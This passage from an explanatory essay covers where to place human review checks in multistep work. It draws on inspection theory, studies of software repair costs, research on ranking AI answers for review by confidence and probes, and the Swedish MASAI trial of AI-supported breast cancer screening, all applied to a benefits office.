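Later researchers allowed for inspectors who make mistakes. In *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* (1974), Eppen and Hurst found that the best policy at a stage usually has a single cut-off, with inspection worthwhile on one side of it and not on the other. But they found exceptions, so a factory can't assume that a single cut-off is best. The field has since expanded to include where to place automatic sensors, which Mandroli, Shrivastava and Ding (2006) review alongside inspection in *A survey of inspection strategy and sensor distribution studies*.

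The advice to inspect everything or nothing doesn't apply to the benefits office, because staff can see features of an application that make an error more likely or more harmful, such as a faint certificate or an income just above the limit. They can check those files and leave others. The office also has to decide how bad a wrongful refusal is, whereas a factory knows the price of a scrapped part.

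*The Critical Horizon* (2026) applies inspection theory to long chains of steps, including AI reasoning, to work out where to put checks so that someone who sees a bad outcome can trace it to the step that caused it. Evenly spaced checks are best if every step loses the same share of the information needed for this. If some steps lose more, the checks should be closer together around those steps. In the benefits office, the greatest loss comes when a whole file becomes a one-page summary, so a check just after that step would help the office find the causes of its errors. But the check that best reveals causes may not prevent the most harm. In this office, checking refusals prevents more harm per hour of review.

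### When late review is better

The same rule can favour the signing check when the early check is slow, as the office found. Comparing a date of birth with a certificate may take three minutes, but working out a self-employed applicant's income from a year of bank statements could take twenty. The office could check dates early for everyone and leave the bank statements to the caseworker who signs.

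Late review also does better when most errors arise late. With refusals already checked, the signing check would match the summary check if the drafting system added about 500 errors a month instead of 160. A new drafting system, or a rule change that the old one doesn't reflect, could easily cause that increase, so the office should repeat the audit after either change.

Sometimes the decisive fact doesn't exist yet when the early check happens. Suppose 300 applicants lose a job or start a new one between the summary and the letter. Their summaries were correct, so checking them wouldn't prevent the resulting errors. If caseworkers look up current wages at signing and catch 80% of these changes, they prevent another 240 errors, which doubles the value of the signing check to 0.6 errors prevented per hour. San Francisco's prosecutors likewise decided on the charges only after the risk assessment.

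A late check may also have a better test available, such as the automatic tests that identified every failed run by the programming agents.

### Do late corrections cost more?

The calculations so far ignore repair costs. If late corrections were very expensive, the value of the signing check would be lower than 0.3. Software engineers have long believed that late corrections are very expensive in their own work. A plausible reason is that one wrong sentence in the description of what a program should do can lead to hundreds of lines of wrong code, along with tests and manuals that someone later has to change.

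Menzies and colleagues, who found no consistent rise in the effort of later fixes across 171 projects, also traced the belief that later fixes take more effort. Nearly every citation led back to engineer Barry Boehm's 1981 book, *Software Engineering Economics*, and related work. The book's data came from large systems built in the 1970s at companies such as IBM. Menzies and colleagues found only nine sources based on data from real projects, and most of those data were no longer available.

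The evidence that repair costs grow could be weak. A table in a 2004 NASA report listed nine "studies" of this growth, but only Boehm's had real project data behind it, and four of the others were fictitious examples. Boehm's figures put the relative cost of fixing a requirements mistake at 1 if engineers find it straight away, 5 during design, 10 during coding and 50 during testing.

Other reports conflict. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM told a workshop that on large projects, fixing a fault after delivery cost 137 times (Toshiba) and 117 times (IBM) as much as fixing it early, but they did not provide the data. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain minor faults took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in the project. On a large missile defence system, changes to the design took about twice the effort of changes made during coding and testing.

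The study of 171 projects can't show whether faults become expensive to fix after delivery, because it counted only fixes made before delivery. The projects were also mostly small, with a median length of about two months, and Boehm himself had found that costs rose less steeply in small projects.

In the benefits office, signing the letter corresponds to delivery. Before that, a caseworker who finds a wrong date can correct it and have the software produce a new draft, which probably takes little longer than correcting the summary. After the letter goes out, a correction may require an appeal and months of back payments, and the applicant may already have fallen behind on the rent. The office therefore has good reason to find errors before it sends the letter, but the software studies don't show that finding them at the summary stage rather than at signing saves much work.

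The effort of correcting errors would change the office's choice only if two checks were close in value. For example, if a summary check took eight minutes instead of three, it would be worth about 0.23 per hour once refusals were also being checked, compared with 0.3 for a check at signing. The signing check would still be better unless the burden of correcting an error at that stage exceeded a quarter of the harm the error would have done. Caseworkers could find out whether it does by recording for a month how long corrections take.

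### Choosing which cases to review

The office can also compare groups of cases at the same stage. The 500 refusals with a listed income of $1,500 to $2,000 include 90 of the 120 wrongful refusals. Checking those 500 takes 50 hours and is worth 7.2 per hour. Checking the other 1,500 refusals is worth 0.8 per hour, which is still more than the office would get from checking summaries next.

Software can go further and rank every case by its estimated chance of being wrong. That uses only one part of the value rule, as Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, point out. A reviewer may spend a long time on a very suspicious answer and still not know how to correct it, while a slightly less suspicious answer contains a wrong number that anyone could replace from the table beside it. Park and colleagues' formula for an answer's review value is

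review value = chance of being wrong × ease of repair × impact ÷ cost of review.

The test used 720 answers built from public financial and scientific data, half of them deliberately wrong. There was enough review time for 144 answers, or 20%.

| | Ranked by risk | Ranked by review value |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that nobody reviewed | 60.5% | 60.0% |
| Wrong answers left after repairs | 88.1% | 71.6% |

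The two rankings found almost the same number of wrong answers, but ranking by risk led to about 43 repairs and ranking by review value led to about 102. Both rankings had to miss at least 60% of the 360 wrong answers, because 144 reviews can cover at most 40% of them.

Ranking by review value corrected more errors but left more of the serious ones. With errors weighted by seriousness, the share left unreviewed rose from 55% to 67%. Under this ranking, only 7% of wrong numbers went unreviewed, compared with half of the answers that reversed a direction, such as a rise reported as a fall. Every answer that overstated the scope of a finding went unreviewed, because Park and colleagues had rated such errors as hard to repair.

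No people took part in the main test. A reviewed error counted as repaired only if fixed rules could produce the correction from the evidence. Park and colleagues chose the repairability and impact scores themselves, and the advantage disappeared when they raised both numbers behind each repairability score by 0.2.

A caseworker also has options that the test gave no credit for. For example, a caseworker who can't tell from the file whether an applicant still has a job can delay the letter and call to find out. An office that ranks cases by review value should therefore count this as a longer review instead of a failed one. It should also set aside some hours for serious errors that are hard to fix. Otherwise caseworkers could spend the month correcting small sums and never reach the applicant whose file is confusing.

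### A better warning makes each hour worth more

The value of an hour of review also depends on how well the ranking separates right answers from wrong ones. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, compared several signals on questions about company accounts, including the model's own judgment of whether its answer was correct and the output of a *probe*, a simple statistical program that estimates the chance of an error from the model's internal activity. Reviewers with time to check 20% of the answers from a small Qwen3 model would see 20% of the errors if they chose at random, 37% if they used the model's own judgment, and 45% if they used the probe.

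The probe helped most when the model was wrong but consistent. About 19% of the Qwen3 model's answers were wrong even though it gave the same answer in eight further attempts. With the same 20% of review time, using the model's own judgment to choose which answers to review caught 23% of these errors, and using the probe caught 40%. For a Llama model, which was less consistent, the probe was only slightly better than the model's own judgment at finding errors overall.

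An office can use a probe only if it runs the model itself, because companies that sell access to a model over the internet don't usually let customers see its internal activity. The office also has to train the probe on examples of the same task, because a probe trained on one set of financial questions did markedly worse on the other set. Wang tested only small models, so the gains may differ with larger ones.

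Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, calculated how much review different AI systems would need to reach the same reliability. Sixteen systems answered 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated how confident it was. Answers above a confidence threshold would stand, and the rest would go to a clinician. The reliability of the whole process is then

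share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers.

Chatrath and colleagues split the questions in half, using one half to set each system's threshold and the other to test it. On the first half, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of questions correctly without review, and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. Showing with 95% confidence that the process was at least 76% reliable required reviewing 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. An office that chose between them on accuracy alone might pick GPT-5.4 and give its reviewers about a third more answers to check.

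Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence better predicted its mistakes. By the formula above, about 84% of its unreviewed answers were right, compared with about 78% of GPT-5.4's.

Comparing systems at a single target can be misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence levels, and no threshold met the target without sending every answer to review. Qwen 3.7 Plus needed review of 61.9% of its answers because the nearest available threshold went well past the target. MiniMax M3 needed only 33.9%, although it was equally accurate and its confidence was a worse guide to its mistakes. GLM-5.2 needed review of only 10.9% and reached an estimated 76.2%, but the test had too few cases to rule out luck. Chatrath and colleagues recommend comparing systems across a range of targets.

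Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time rather than having clinicians review the answers, so no process in the study could be more than 90% reliable. Real reviewers might do worse, since they would receive the cases the system found hardest and might see the system's answer first. Sonnet 5's threshold would still have met the target with reviewers who were right 68% of the time, but GPT-5.4's would have required about 81%. An office should measure its reviewers' accuracy on the cases it would send them before relying on a calculation like this.

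### A trial with 105,934 women

MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, tested such a system with real reviewers and patients. In half of the trial, two radiologists read every mammogram, as in standard screening. In the other half, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they had to turn on the system's marks on suspicious areas, and were instructed to do so at the end of the reading.

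*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) counts the *interval cancers* over two years of follow-up. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. They are the closest equivalent to escapes at the benefits office, though some may have started growing only after the screening.

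| | Two readers for everyone | AI sets the number of readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) |
| False alarms | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |

The AI-supported group needed 44% fewer readings, and radiologists found more than twice as many cancers per reading. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance (ratio 0.88, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), but the result met the trial's standard that the new method be no more than 20% worse.

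Radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI-supported group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers might therefore have been found at a later screening, and a few might never have caused harm. Finding a cancer earlier can still make treatment easier, and most of the extra ones were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Two years is too short to show how many lives this saves.

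The trial also can't show how much of the gain came from moving the second readings, because the AI system set the number of readers, marked suspicious areas and showed radiologists its risk scores. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to influence radiologists, expecting them to be more alert to cancer in high-risk images and less likely to raise false alarms in the others. A trial that used the scores to assign readers but hid them during the reading could separate these effects.

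The radiologists were told to call back every woman the system placed in the highest-risk 1.2% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they called back only 38.9% of these women. Most of the radiologists had years of experience and read thousands of mammograms a year. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* notes that the results may not hold for less experienced staff or in other countries, and that the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine.

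In the Swedish trial, a radiologist read every mammogram, even those with the lowest scores, so a woman given a wrong score could miss only the second reading. The benefits office could likewise have a caseworker read every application and use the sorting system only to decide which ones a second caseworker should read.
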